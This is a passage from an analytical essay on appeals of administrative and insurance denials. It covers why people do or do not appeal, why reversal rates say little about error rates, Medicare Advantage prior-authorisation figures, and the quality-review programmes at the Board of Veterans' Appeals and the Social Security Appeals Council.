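*The Appeal of Internal Review* (2003), by Dave Cowan and Simon Halliday, draws on interviews with people in England whose local councils had refused them help with homelessness. Some did not know they could ask for a review, some doubted the council would change its mind, and some were too worn out to continue.

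Most disability claimants who appealed between 2008 and 2019 waited more than a year for a final decision, and the median wait reached 839 days for claims filed in fiscal year 2015. GAO found that about 48,000 people filed for bankruptcy while waiting for a final decision between 2014 and 2019, and that 109,725 died waiting between 2008 and 2019. These figures show how ill and how short of money many appellants are, though they don't establish that the delay caused the bankruptcies or deaths.

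Most of these reasons fit into an inequality. A person appeals if *pB* is greater than *c*, where *p* is her own estimate of her chance of winning, *B* is the value of winning, and *c* is the burden of appealing, including time, worry and any risk of ending up worse off. *My Taxes are Too Darn High* (Nathan, Perez-Truglia and Zentner, 2020) tested both sides of this trade-off with a field experiment on property tax and found that expected savings and the difficulty of filing both play a significant part in the decision to appeal.

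Suppose two Chicago homeowners have houses worth $200,000 and $543,000. The county has overvalued each house by 10 percent, and each owner thinks she has an even chance of winning an appeal. At Chicago's 2022 effective tax rate of 1.69 percent, a successful appeal would save about $340 a year on the cheaper house and $920 on the other, so the expected gains are $170 and $460. If each owner values the time and trouble of filing at $300, only the owner of the more expensive house appeals, although the county made the same percentage error on both.

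The strength of a case affects whether someone appeals only if she can recognise it. A person with a strong case will not appeal if she thinks it is hopeless, and people will appeal weak cases that they believe are strong.

### Half of patients, or fewer than one claim in 100?

The Commonwealth Fund's finding that half of patients appeal is hard to reconcile with what insurers report. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) analyses insurers' records for plans sold on HealthCare.gov, the federal website for individual insurance. Patients appealed at least 262,982 of about 85 million denied claims for in-network care, or 0.3 percent. The Commonwealth Fund survey's figure for denied claims is 47 percent, about 150 times as high.

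Missing data can't explain this difference. The government hides any count below ten, but with 157 insurers reporting, that could hide only about 1,400 appeals. The survey also covers refusals to approve care in advance, which the insurers' records leave out, but this explains little because the 47 percent applies only to care that people had already received.

A more likely explanation is that the two sources count different things. Insurers count claims, and a single illness can produce dozens. A quarter of the reasons insurers gave for denials were administrative, such as a duplicate claim or missing information. A doctor's office can often sort out these problems without the patient hearing about them. Survey respondents report only the denials they noticed and remember.

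The word "appeal" can also mean different things to patients and insurers. John planned to ask his physical therapist to reword the request and resubmit it. He would probably call that an appeal, but an insurer might record it as a new request. In KFF's 2023 survey, only one in ten insured adults who had had insurance problems said they had filed a formal appeal.

These differences can greatly change the measured appeal rate. In an invented example, 100 patients each have 20 denied claims but hear about only one. Forty-seven of the patients complain in some way, and ten of those file a formal appeal. A survey that counts any complaint as an appeal would find that 47 percent of patients appealed. The insurer's records would show ten appeals from 2,000 denied claims, or 0.5 percent.

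The survey's estimate may also be too high. Response rates ranged from 1.5 to 14.4 percent, depending on how the researchers contacted people, and patients who had fought their insurer may have been more likely to respond. Still, the survey is probably the better guide to how many patients object to a denial they know about. The insurers' records are a better guide to the very small number of denials that are formally reviewed.

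### What changes the number of appeals

A clearer denial letter could help people who don't know that they can appeal or whom to contact. It would help less for people who expect to lose anyway, and a reminder probably wouldn't help them much either.

Personal help may do more. In *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI*, Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2026) tested an AI chatbot for property tax appeals with 645 households in Dallas County, Texas. All could use a website, and some were also offered the chatbot. Of those, 78 percent tried it. Access to the chatbot raised the share who filed an appeal without hiring an agent from 41.4 to 50.5 percent.

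The increase was smaller among less-advantaged households, so a tool offered equally to everyone may have widened the gap between them and other households. The high starting rate suggests that the people who joined the trial already had some interest in appealing. A chatbot might be less help to people who don't open the county's letter.

The main result measures whether owners filed appeals, not whether they won, so it doesn't show whether the added appeals were as strong as the rest. An owner whom the chatbot persuaded to file a hopeless appeal would raise the filing rate as much as one with a large error to correct. The transcripts give some reason for optimism, because they suggest that the chatbot helped people judge the information they had and act on it.

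Information that has nothing to do with the strength of people's cases can also affect whether they appeal. Giaccobasso, Nathan and colleagues (2022), in *Where Do My Tax Dollars Go*, gave households information about how much of their property tax goes to public schools. They found that beliefs about this share affect whether people file an appeal, even though it has no bearing on whether the county valued their homes correctly. In a separate experiment, Nathan, Perez-Truglia and Zentner (2024), in *Paying Your Fair Share*, found that households are willing to pay more property tax if they think others are paying their share. So if appeals fall after an agency rewrites its letters, the agency can't assume it is making fewer mistakes.

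Legal representation can even reduce the number of appeals. Hoynes, Maestas and Strand (2022), in *Legal Representation in Disability Claims*, studied applicants for US disability benefits who had a representative from the start. Comparing them directly with other applicants would be misleading, because applicants who find a lawyer early may differ from those who don't. The researchers instead compared places and times in which disability law firms had different shares of the appeals market. These differences affect whether an applicant gets a lawyer for the initial claim but should have little to do with how disabled that applicant is.

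Having a representative raised the chance of an initial award by 23 percentage points for applicants who might or might not have found one. It had no detectable effect on whether they eventually got benefits, but it shortened the average case by almost a year.

Hoynes and colleagues estimate the fall in the chance of an appeal at 45 percentage points in one version of *Legal Representation in Disability Claims* and 60 in another. Even on the lower figure, the 23 points of extra initial awards can explain only about half of the fall. The rest must come from people who lost at first and chose not to appeal. The share who eventually won benefits did not detectably change, so most of those appeals would probably have failed.

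A lower appeal rate can be good if it comes from better first decisions and fewer hopeless cases. In Cook County, minority neighbourhoods had low appeal rates but a higher chance of winning, which looks much more like people with good cases failing to appeal.

The usual fee arrangement gives lawyers little reason to help early. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Legal Representation in Social Security Disability Insurance Claims*, representatives received 25 percent of a successful claimant's past-due benefits, up to $6,000. Past-due benefits build up while a claimant waits, so a lawyer who won at the first decision could earn much less than one who won after a long appeal. Even so, early representation had become more common.

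## What does a reversal rate reveal about the error rate?

Even when people win most of their appeals, it doesn't follow that most of the original decisions were wrong. The decisions that people appeal may differ from the ones they accept, and a reviewer can reverse a decision for reasons other than a mistake. Critics often draw that conclusion anyway. Plaintiffs suing over nH Predict, software that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, used roughly this reasoning when they alleged a 90 percent error rate.

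US health insurers publish reversal figures covering millions of denials, so it is possible to work out how much those figures can establish.

### Four wins in every five appeals

Medicare is the US public health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people. More than half of those enrolled now get their coverage through Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays private insurers a fixed monthly amount for each member. An insurer that spends less on care can therefore make more profit. One way to control spending is prior authorisation, where the insurer must approve a treatment before the patient receives it.

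Insurers decided 52.8 million of these requests in 2024 and wholly or partly denied 4.1 million, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the denials, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7 percent of the appealed denials. That comes to about 470,000 appeals, 380,000 reversals, and 3.6 million denials that nobody appealed.

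Across insurers, the appeal rate ranged from 1.6 percent at Kaiser to 19.9 percent at CVS Health, and the reversal rate from 51.0 percent at Kaiser to 95.5 percent at Centene. None of these figures separates denials that involved AI from the rest. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) notes that a bill in Congress would require Medicare Advantage insurers to report how many requests they approve or deny using AI.

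### Did the reversal rate fall in 2025?

In the same KFF analysis, from August 2026, the reversal rates for 2025 were 67 percent in Medicare Advantage, 47 percent in Medicaid plans run by private insurers, and 43 percent in plans sold on HealthCare.gov. The Medicare Advantage figure is 14 points lower than the previous year's, but the two may not be comparable.

| | 2024 figure (80.7%) | 2025 figure (67%) |
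|---|---|---|
| Requests | All prior authorisation requests | Standard requests only, leaving out urgent ones |
| Insurers | All that report to the government | Six large insurers, with 69% of members |
| Averaging | All reversals divided by all decided appeals | Reported percentages, weighted by membership |
| Level of appeal | The insurer's own review | Possibly external review as well |

The averaging method alone could produce a gap of this size. For example, two insurers might have equal membership, but one decides 9,000 appeals and reverses 90 percent of them, while the other decides 1,000 and reverses 40 percent. Together they reverse 8,500 of 10,000 appeals, or 85 percent, but their average weighted by membership is 65 percent. KFF had to weight by membership because the rules required insurers to publish percentages but not the counts used to calculate them. Without those counts,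 a reported reversal rate of zero may mean that an insurer rejected every appeal or that it received none.

It is unclear which level of appeal the figures cover, because government guidance tells insurers to combine internal and external reviews, but officials seem to have added that instruction only in early 2026. The 2025 figures for the three markets at least share a method, although the markets' members differ in age and health and probably need different kinds of care.

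### What the figures can rule out

Let *a* be the appeal rate, *r* the reversal rate, and *u* the share of unappealed denials that were wrong. Assume for now that reviewers decide every appeal correctly, so that every reversal corrects a wrongful denial and every denial they uphold was right. The share of all denials that were wrong, *e*, is then

*e* = *ar* + (1 − *a*)*u*

In the invented agency with 1,000 claims, the appeal rate *a* is 0.25 and the reversal rate *r* is 0.5. Of the 300 denials that nobody appealed, 30 were wrong, so *u* is 0.1. The formula gives an error rate of 0.125 + 0.075, or 20 percent. A real agency knows *a* and *r* but has no all-knowing auditor to supply *u*.

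For Medicare Advantage in 2024, *ar* is 0.115 × 0.807, or 9.3 percent. The rest depends on a number that nobody has measured for that year:

| If this share of unappealed denials was wrong | This share of all denials was wrong | Wrongful denials |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3% | 380,000 |
| 10% | 18.1% | 740,000 |
| 50% | 53.5% | 2.2 million |
| 80.7%, the same as for appeals | 80.7% | 3.3 million |
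| All | 97.8% | 4.0 million |

So the appeal figures are consistent with an error rate anywhere from about 9 to 98 percent. The width of that range is 1 − *a*, or 88.5 points, whatever the reversal rate. At Kaiser, where members appealed so few denials, the range is 0.8 to 99.2 percent.

Even this range holds only if reviewers never make mistakes. The lower limit can fall below 9 percent if they sometimes grant appeals they should reject, and the upper limit can rise above 98 percent if they sometimes uphold wrongful denials.

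The formula also leaves out wrongful grants. Medicare Advantage insurers fully approved 48.7 million requests in 2024. If 1 percent of those approvals were wrong, insurers made 487,000 such errors, more than the number of denials reversed on appeal.

The trend over time gives weak evidence about *u*. KFF reports that the appeal rate rose from 7.5 percent in 2019 to 11.5 percent in 2024, while the reversal rate stayed above 80 percent throughout. If people had appealed only their strongest cases in 2019, the additional appeals should have been weaker and the reversal rate should have dropped noticeably. It didn't, so people probably left many denials unchallenged in 2019 that they could have overturned. But membership grew by half over the period and the rules on denials changed, so the mix of denials differed between the two years. The success of a few more appeals is also weak evidence about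 the 88.5 percent of denials that still go unappealed.

### How a reversal rate can mislead

Care after a hospital stay is a good test of comparing services by reversal rate. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) examined 19 Medicare Advantage insurers' decisions from June 2024. Its *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers skilled nursing facilities, which give short-term nursing and therapy. Its *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* covers rehabilitation facilities, which offer more intensive therapy, and long-term hospitals, which treat patients with several serious conditions. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) brings the results together. The last three rows below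 follow from the first three.

| | Nursing facility | Rehabilitation facility | Long-term hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests denied | 12% | 54% | 65% |
| Denials appealed | 18% | 31% | 36% |
| Appeals that led to a reversal | 95% | 43% | 36% |
| Share of all denials reversed | 17% | 13% | 13% |
| Reversed denials per 100 requests | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| Possible share of denials that were wrong | 17–99% | 13–82% | 13–77% |

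Insurers reversed 17 percent of all their denials for nursing facilities and 13 percent for long-term hospitals. This difference is much smaller than the one between their reversal rates, which make their decisions on nursing facilities look far worse. (For comparison, 14 percent of people denied Supplemental Security Income in the 2019 group eventually won.) Per 100 requests, however, appeals overturned four times as many denials for long-term hospitals as for nursing facilities, because insurers denied so many more of the requests for long-term hospitals.

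The 17, 13 and 13 percent are lower limits, and the true error rates could be far higher, so none of this proves that the three kinds of denial were about equally accurate. HHS OIG argues that the 95 percent figure raises concerns about nursing facility denials that nobody appealed. The figure is a fair reason to review those denials, but it isn't an estimate of how many were wrong.

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, had a similar pattern in 2022. KFF found that it reversed 63.9 percent of appeals about medical equipment and 26.3 percent of appeals about ambulance transport. But people appealed only 1.5 percent of equipment denials, compared with 19.6 percent of ambulance denials. As a result, about 1 percent of all equipment denials and 5 percent of all ambulance denials were reversed.

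### Why reviewers change a decision

Sometimes the first decision was a mistake. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) describes an insurer that refused to pay $336 for a cancer patient's radiation treatment, saying it had no prior authorisation on file. It did, but its reviewer had missed it. The insurer paid after the clinic sent a screenshot.

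In other cases the reviewer has evidence that the first decision-maker lacked. An insurer may refuse to cover an out-of-network specialist because the request didn't include a referral, then approve the request once the referral arrives. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Appeal Outcomes and Audit Findings Raise Concerns* (2018) gives this example and says the original denial may have been correct given the information available at the time.

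Disability benefit appeals in the United Kingdom are the classic example of new evidence given in person. People who are refused Personal Independence Payment, which helps with the extra costs of disability, can appeal to an independent tribunal. For years they have won more than half of the appeals that reach a hearing. The panel normally includes a doctor and a member with experience of disability, and it can ask a claimant what happens when she tries to cook a meal or walk to a shop. The Department for Work and Pensions, which makes the initial decision, has often attributed its losses to oral evidence that its officials never heard.

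That explanation doesn't fully excuse the department, because most claimants have already described their difficulties to an assessor. If the assessor didn't ask the right question or didn't write down the answer, the evidence is new to the tribunal file, but the department caused the gap. US insurers have the same problem. In 2015, government auditors cited 79 Medicare Advantage contracts for inappropriate denials, according to HHS OIG. In 67 of them, one fault was that the insurer hadn't made a proper effort to get missing information before it decided.

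A reversal attributed to new evidence can also be the correction of an ordinary mistake. One insurer denied a CT scan to a patient with endometrial cancer, then approved it five weeks later, after the patient's doctor had appealed and sent more information. The recorded reason for that reversal would probably be "new evidence", but the doctors who reviewed the case for HHS OIG concluded that the original request had already contained enough information to approve the scan.

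A reviewer may also apply a different standard. A 69-year-old still had pain and weakness in one hand five months after a fall, and the insurer refused an MRI scan because its own criteria required an inconclusive x-ray first. Medicare's coverage rule has no such requirement, and the insurer reversed its refusal on appeal. The first reviewer may not have made an error, though. Officials at the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, told HHS OIG that insurers could add their own criteria if these were evidence-based and didn't contradict Medicare's rules. A later, stricter regulation, which applies to coverage from 2024, requires insurers to follow traditional Medicare's criteria. If the x-ray requirement were unlawful under that regulation, it would be a systemic error, and each successful appeal would correct it for only one patient.

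Reviewers can also simply disagree. US asylum decisions vary about as much as those of the Social Security judges whom Coglianese mentions. Taylor (2008), in *Refugee Roulette in an Administrative Law Context*, discusses a study by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, in which immigration judges granted 7 percent of Chinese applicants' claims in Atlanta, 47 percent nationally and 76 percent in Orlando. The cases in Atlanta and Orlando might have differed, but grant rates for Chinese applicants also ranged from zero to 68 percent among officers in a single regional office. Taylor finds the evidence of disparities convincing but considers the study's attempts to explain them by judges' gender and ideology only preliminary.

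Disagreement can produce a high reversal rate without any clear mistakes. Suppose 1,000 claims are all so close that the law would permit either result, and each official grants half of them at random. The first official denies 500. If all 500 people appeal, a second official grants 250 of their claims, and the reversal rate is 50 percent. The second official would also have denied 250 of the 500 claims that the first one granted. An agency could check for this by giving reviewers both granted and denied claims without revealing the original result. If they overturn grants about as often as denials, much of the reversal rate probably comes from disagreement.

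### When an insurer would rather give in

Medicare Advantage has an unusual feature that may raise its reversal rate. If an insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an outside body, the Independent Review Entity. When that body disagrees, the insurer's "star rating" suffers. Good ratings bring bonus payments and may attract members.

Medicaid plans run by private insurers have no automatic external medical review, unlike Medicare Advantage plans. HHS OIG's *High Rates of Prior Authorization Denials by Some Plans* found that these Medicaid plans reversed 36 percent of appealed denials in 2019, compared with 82 percent in Medicare Advantage. The Independent Review Entity reversed only 9 percent of the denials that Medicare Advantage insurers had upheld. HHS OIG suggests a "sentinel effect", in which insurers check their denials more carefully because they know an outsider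 will review any they uphold.

Insurers may also reverse some denials without thinking they were wrong. KFF points out that an insurer that expects few appeals might reverse a denial rather than risk its rating, whatever the merits of the case. It would still save money on the patients who never appealed.

The results for care after a hospital stay suggest that concession doesn't fully explain the reversals. All three kinds of care are subject to the same automatic review, yet insurers reversed 95 percent of appealed denials for nursing facilities and only 36 percent for long-term hospitals. Cost might explain part of the gap. In 2023, traditional Medicare paid an average of $16,000 for a nursing facility stay and $43,000 for a long-term hospital stay, so conceding a nursing facility case costs less. But the nursing facility denials may also have been harder to defend, and the reversal rates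 alone don't show which explanation matters more.

The comparison with Medicaid also does not prove that automatic review caused the higher reversal rate. The Medicaid and Medicare Advantage plans cover different people, and in 2019 the Medicaid plans denied 12.5 percent of requests while the Medicare Advantage plans denied 5.7 percent. Still, the Medicaid figures are a reason not to treat a low reversal rate as reassuring. In the states that offered Medicaid patients an optional external medical review, patients requested one for only 5 percent of upheld denials, and the reviewers reversed 46 percent of those.

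### How disputes select themselves

Legal scholars have known for decades that the cases reaching a judge are an odd sample of all disputes. The standard account is *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), by George Priest and Benjamin Klein. They considered a plaintiff and a defendant who can settle or go to trial. Let *P* be the plaintiff's own estimate of the chance that she will win, and *D* the defendant's estimate of that same chance. Let *J* be the amount at stake, and *K* the extra cost to both sides together of a trial rather than a settlement. They go to trial only if

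*P* − *D* > *K*/*J*

If $100,000 is at stake and a trial would cost the two sides $30,000 more than settling, a trial makes sense only if the plaintiff's estimate of the plaintiff's chance of winning is at least 30 percentage points higher than the defendant's. Otherwise, some settlement would leave both better off.

In a clear case, both sides make nearly the same prediction, so they settle. Large disagreements happen mostly in close cases, and plaintiffs win about half of those. In the model, the plaintiffs' success rate at trial approaches 50 percent as both sides get better at predicting, provided they have equal amounts at stake. This holds whether defendants were at fault in most of the original disputes or in very few, so someone who saw only the trials would learn almost nothing about how often defendants break the law.

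The model needs some changes to fit insurance appeals. An insurer's reversal of its own denial is rather like a settlement, and review by the Independent Review Entity is the nearest thing to a trial. The entity's 9 percent reversal rate is far below the 50 percent the model predicts when both sides have equal stakes. Here the stakes are unequal, because the patient cares about one treatment while the insurer also has its rating to protect. Priest and Klein expected the side with more at stake to settle the cases it might lose and so win more of those that remain. The 9 percent rate fits that prediction, but it could also be low because most of the remaining denials were correct.

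The patient and her doctor, not the insurer, make the earlier choice of whether to appeal at all. A doctor's office that deals with the same insurer every week may know which denials it can overturn and appeal only those. The unappealed denials would then be correct much more often than the appealed ones, and *u* would be far below *r*. But if patients with strong cases are often too ill or too confused to appeal, *u* could be close to *r* or even above it. In Cook County, some homeowners with good cases didn't appeal. Appeal records don't cover unappealed cases, so they can't show which pattern is more common.

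### Looking at the denials nobody appealed

To find *u*, someone has to re-examine a random sample of denials. HHS OIG did this for 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers, which covered nearly 80 percent of members. It drew 250 denials at random from all the prior authorisation denials these insurers issued in the first week of June 2019, using different sampling rates for insurers with more or fewer denials. Of the 250 files, 247 were usable.

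Coding experts checked each file against Medicare's rules and sent cases that depended on medical need to a doctor. If the doctor thought the treatment was unnecessary, the denial normally stood. If the doctor thought it was necessary, a panel of three doctors had to agree before the case could count as a wrongful denial. The method was therefore more likely to miss wrongful denials than to count proper denials as wrongful, though it relied on records the insurers supplied.

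An estimated 13.3 percent of the denials (95 percent confidence interval, 8.9 to 19.3 percent), or about 1,630 in one week, were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. Insurers reversed about 340 of these within three months, so roughly four in five were still in place.

In the sample, insurers reversed every one of these wrongful denials that anyone appealed, but most people didn't appeal. If the national appeal rate for 2019, 7.5 percent, also applied to these insurers, about 11 percent of the unappealed denials were wrong. The reversal rate that year was 82 percent, so assuming that unappealed denials were wrong as often as appealed ones would have overestimated their error rate about sevenfold.

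HHS OIG's sample also suggests that many reversals didn't correct a clear mistake. Across Medicare Advantage in 2019, insurers reversed about 6 percent of all denials on appeal (7.5 percent were appealed, and 82 percent of those were reversed). In the sample, only 2.8 percent of denials both met the rules and were reversed within three months. Some reversals may have come later, and the two figures cover somewhat different groups of insurers. But we would expect such a gap if new evidence, disagreement and concessions accounted for a good share of successful appeals.

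Using a sample of 247 files, HHS OIG narrowed the error rate among denials to a range of about 10 points, while the 470,000 appeals of 2024 leave a range of almost 89 points. More appeals of the same kind would narrow that range very little, because the uncertainty comes from the denials that people don't appeal.

Random checks can also find faults that no one has complained about. HHS OIG drew a similar sample of refusals to pay for care that patients had already received, and estimated that 18 percent were wrong. In one case, an insurer had refused to pay a $108 physical therapy claim. When HHS OIG asked for the file, the insurer discovered that its software had matched the therapist to the wrong tax number, which made an in-network provider look out-of-network. The same fault may have affected 163 other claims.

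Only a random sample, or a review of every file, can estimate the error rate among decisions that nobody appealed. But neither of these samples included approvals, so they couldn't measure wrongful grants. An audit of paid claims can, and a recent one shows how much the result depends on the standard reviewers use. HHS OIG's *Unclear Medicare Requirements Led to Differing Interpretations of Inpatient Rehabilitation Facility Documentation* (2026) sampled 200 claims that traditional Medicare had paid to rehabilitation facilities, and an independent medical reviewer decided that only 42 met Medicare's requirements.

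Industry groups reviewed the other 158 and reported an error rate in "the high teens to low twenties." They identified 19 claims they thought were valid, and CMS agreed on 14. The three sides read the same records, and HHS OIG blamed unclear rules for the disagreement.

Medicare Advantage insurers deny 54 percent of requests for care in rehabilitation facilities. Presumably, a reviewer as strict as the one in this audit would find many of those denials correct, and a reviewer from the industry would find far fewer correct. A larger sample would make each reviewer's estimate more precise, but CMS would still have to decide what its rules require.

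## Do appeals and quality checks improve later decisions?

When an appeal succeeds, one person gets a better decision. The evidence that the next person gets one too is thin.

### Why agencies learn little from single appeals

Each appeal depends on its own facts. If a judge grants the warehouse worker's claim because he believes she can't sit for more than 20 minutes, the examiner who refused her can't infer much about the next claimant with a bad back. The examiner would have to see many similar reversals to tell a mistake from a difference of opinion, and may never hear about this one.

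*A Government Success Story* (Ray and Lubbers, 2015) describes a similar problem with judges at Social Security, where Gerald Ray was a senior judge on the Appeals Council. For years, Council members had sent cases back to judges for much the same reasons, so the orders weren't changing how judges worked. The agency's random quality checks weren't changing it either. Reviewers mainly checked whether the outcome of each case was appropriate and put their findings in reports, and most judges never learned how their own decisions had fared in the checks.

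Agencies also reward speed. The Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears veterans' disputes over benefits, decided 52,661 cases in 2017 and 85,288 in 2018, a 62 percent increase, according to *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, from the Stanford economic policy institute SIEPR. A judge who takes time to study past reversals falls behind on current cases.

Britain has had the same difficulties. In about 2016, according to Thomas and Tomlinson's *Mapping current issues in administrative justice*, the Department for Work and Pensions made around 12 million benefit decisions a year. Claimants asked for an internal review ("mandatory reconsideration") about 300,000 times a year and took about 150,000 cases to a tribunal. Across the main types of appeal, tribunals found for the appellant in 30 to 47 percent of cases. Thomas and Tomlinson blame poor first decisions on junior,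 badly trained staff who work quickly under complicated rules and performance targets. They also suspect that some officials tolerate weak decisions because they assume people will appeal and judges will fix the errors, although many people never appeal.

The department did try to learn from the appeals it lost. In a pilot scheme, tribunals gave their main reason for each reversal, and the department passed these reasons on to the original decision-makers, who found them helpful. But it is hard to draw general lessons from 150,000 appeals a year, especially if the feedback arrives late or different judges give conflicting reasons.

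Whether appeals improve later decisions also depends on whether the agency is willing to learn from them. The Home Office, which decides immigration cases, claimed to take account of feedback from tribunals while routinely challenging their rulings against it. The share of asylum appeals that succeeded rose from 22 percent in 2007 to 41 percent in 2016. A reversal rate can rise for many reasons, but a rise is not what we would normally expect if the Home Office were learning from its errors.

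Britain's tax authority put internal reviews and litigation in one office of about 900 people, which also visits local teams to find recurring problems. Thomas and Tomlinson think this gave the office more influence over front-line staff. The arrangement is promising, but greater influence doesn't prove that decisions improved.

### Sampling instead of waiting for complaints

Mashaw proposed making managers responsible for accuracy rather than adding more hearings. Managers would check samples of all decisions and fix the causes of the errors they found. His work was the basis for a 1973 recommendation that federal agencies adopt "statistical quality assurance reporting systems", according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Quality of Mass Justice*.

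The number of files this takes is surprisingly small. Let *p* be the error rate the agency expects and *m* the margin of error it will accept. For the usual 95 percent confidence level, the number of randomly chosen files it needs is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

If an agency expects an error rate of 10 percent and wants a margin of 3 percentage points, it needs to review 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009, or about 384 files. If skilled reviewers find errors in 38 of them, the agency can estimate that about 10 percent of all its decisions are wrong, with a likely range of 7 to 13 percent.

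| Margin around a 10% error rate | Files needed |
|---|---|
| ±5 points | 138 |
| ±3 points | 384 |
| ±1.5 points | 1,537 |
| ±1 point | 3,457 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many files. The total number of decisions hardly matters, so 384 files are about as informative for 10 million decisions as for 100,000. A sample that includes grants as well as denials also measures wrongful grants.

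A sample is much worse at finding rare faults. A software error that affects one claim in 1,000 would produce 100 wrong decisions in 100,000, but a sample of 384 would have a 68 percent chance of including none of them. The formula also assumes that reviewers recognise the errors they see, which proved badly wrong at the Board of Veterans' Appeals.

### A 15-year experiment that nobody planned

The Board is part of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). Veterans who lose there can appeal to an independent court, the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims, which often "remands" cases (sends them back for a new decision). In 1998 the Board set up a quality review programme to measure its accuracy and reduce the number of remands.

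The programme worked like this:

1. A judge's draft decision was ready to go out.
2. The Board picked 5 to 10 percent of these drafts at random.
3. A team of full-time staff attorneys checked them for legal errors.
4. If the team found an error, it sent the judge a memo, and the judge could correct the draft before the veteran received it.

Random selection made this a natural experiment. The reviewed and unreviewed drafts came from the same judges and covered the same kinds of claims, so any consistent difference in what happened to them later should be the effect of the review.

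*Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) analysed nearly 600,000 cases from 2002 to 2016. Quality review had no appreciable effect on whether veterans appealed or whether the court overturned or remanded the decision. The estimates were precise, so a small sample doesn't explain the result.

Ho and colleagues' explanation is that the programme's two aims conflicted. Every error the team reported lowered the Board's "accuracy rate", which the Board published and presented to Congress. A strict reviewer would have corrected more decisions but made the Board look worse. The team judged drafts very leniently, and the published rate stayed between 91 and 95 percent for more than a decade, according to SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*. When veterans appealed decisions that the team had passed as free of error, the court still remanded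 nearly three-quarters of them.

Veterans and their lawyers choose which decisions to appeal, so this figure doesn't mean that three-quarters of all the approved decisions were defective. But if the team had been catching the errors that mattered to the court, the drafts it checked should have done better in court than the drafts it didn't check.

VA's own general counsel had questioned the accuracy rate in 2010 because so many cases were coming back. David Ames, who once ran the review office and later helped write the study, told SIEPR that he had come to suspect the work wasn't helping veterans.

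The experiment compares drafts that the team reviewed with drafts that it didn't. If the memos had taught judges to write better decisions in general, both groups would have improved, and the comparison alone would not have shown it. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that review didn't help the reviewed cases, but weaker evidence that judges learned nothing. It also tested a lenient kind of review, and a stricter one might have worked.

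### What auditors found, and what the Board replied

GAO, the congressional audit office, examined the same programme several years later. Curda (2023), in *VA Disability Benefits*, told Congress that by then reviewers were looking only for errors the Board considered "undebatable". A majority of the reviewers and their chief had to agree that something was an error before they could send a memo, which the judge was free to ignore. The Board didn't track whether judges made the corrections. One official calculated the accuracy rate, and nobody checked the work. The Board had also lost the original error data for two of the four years GAO examined.

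The sampling was reasonably good. In fiscal year 2022, reviewers found errors in 144 (8.1 percent) of the 1,779 draft decisions they checked under the newer of the Board's two appeal systems. From this, GAO estimated that between 1,620 and 2,220 of that year's 23,529 decisions under the newer system contained an error of the kind the Board counted.

The problem was that the Board counted only undebatable errors. From 2019 to 2022, the court wholly or partly remanded more than 80 percent of the cases that reached it. About three-quarters of the reasons it gave concerned inadequate explanations of the Board's findings. Lawyers can usually argue about whether an explanation is adequate, so the Board's reviewers would presumably let many of these problems pass, however large the sample.

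The Board accepted one of GAO's four recommendations, to monitor what judges do with feedback. It agreed in principle with two others, to write down its methods and to study the causes of errors and remands. It rejected the fourth, to study whether its judges decide consistently, because it thought forcing consistency would threaten their independence. Curda replied that the aim was to find misunderstandings of the law, and that judges would remain free to disagree about the facts.

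The Board also argued that remands are a poor measure of quality. Most come from agreements between the veteran's lawyer and VA's lawyers, which a court clerk approves without a judge examining the case. The court reverses the Board outright in only one or two dozen of the 7,000 to 9,000 appeals filed each year, and veterans appeal fewer than 8 percent of the Board's decisions.

Court officials told GAO that these agreements generally involve VA acknowledging an error or a need for more information, though the two sides may settle for reasons other than a clear mistake. Reversals are rare partly because the court can overturn a finding of fact only if it is "clearly erroneous". The 92 percent figure means very little because it includes veterans who won and may include others who gave up.

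The Board says that more than one official has calculated the accuracy rate since January 2024. In June 2024, it reported that judges must now say in writing whether they accept a reviewer's feedback. The web page for GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), which includes updates from 2024, still lists all four recommendations as open. A 2025 bill would require VA to measure errors and, where feasible, correct them before final decisions, according to Congress.wiki's *Veterans Claims Quality Improvement Act of 2025*.

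### Turning remands into data at Social Security

Social Security's Appeals Council also had cases coming back for the same reasons, but it tried a different solution. In March 2008 it began recording what was wrong with each decision in a standard form. Council members had mapped the agency's rules as a decision tree with about 2,000 possible outcomes. Staff reviewing a case answered questions based on that tree to check whether the judge had considered each issue the rules required. The full set grew to more than 500 questions.

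The Council combined data from thousands of remands into "heat maps", coloured grids that show where errors cluster. If one judge kept making the same mistake, the Council could send that judge a short training module on it through a tool called "How MI Doing?". If nearly every judge made the mistake, the policy was probably unclear and needed rewriting. A single appeal can't show which of these problems caused the mistake.

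From 2011 the Council also reviewed a random sample of 3,500 to 7,100 unappealed decisions a year. Social Security had ten regions at the time, so even the smallest sample gave about 350 files for each, enough for reliable regional figures. The samples were far too small to assess individual judges, so the Council ran separate reviews of 60 or more cases for that purpose.

At first, the random sample consisted mainly of awards, so the Council could use it to find wrongful grants but not wrongful denials that claimants hadn't appealed. Ray and Lubbers say the Council hoped to add unappealed denials later.

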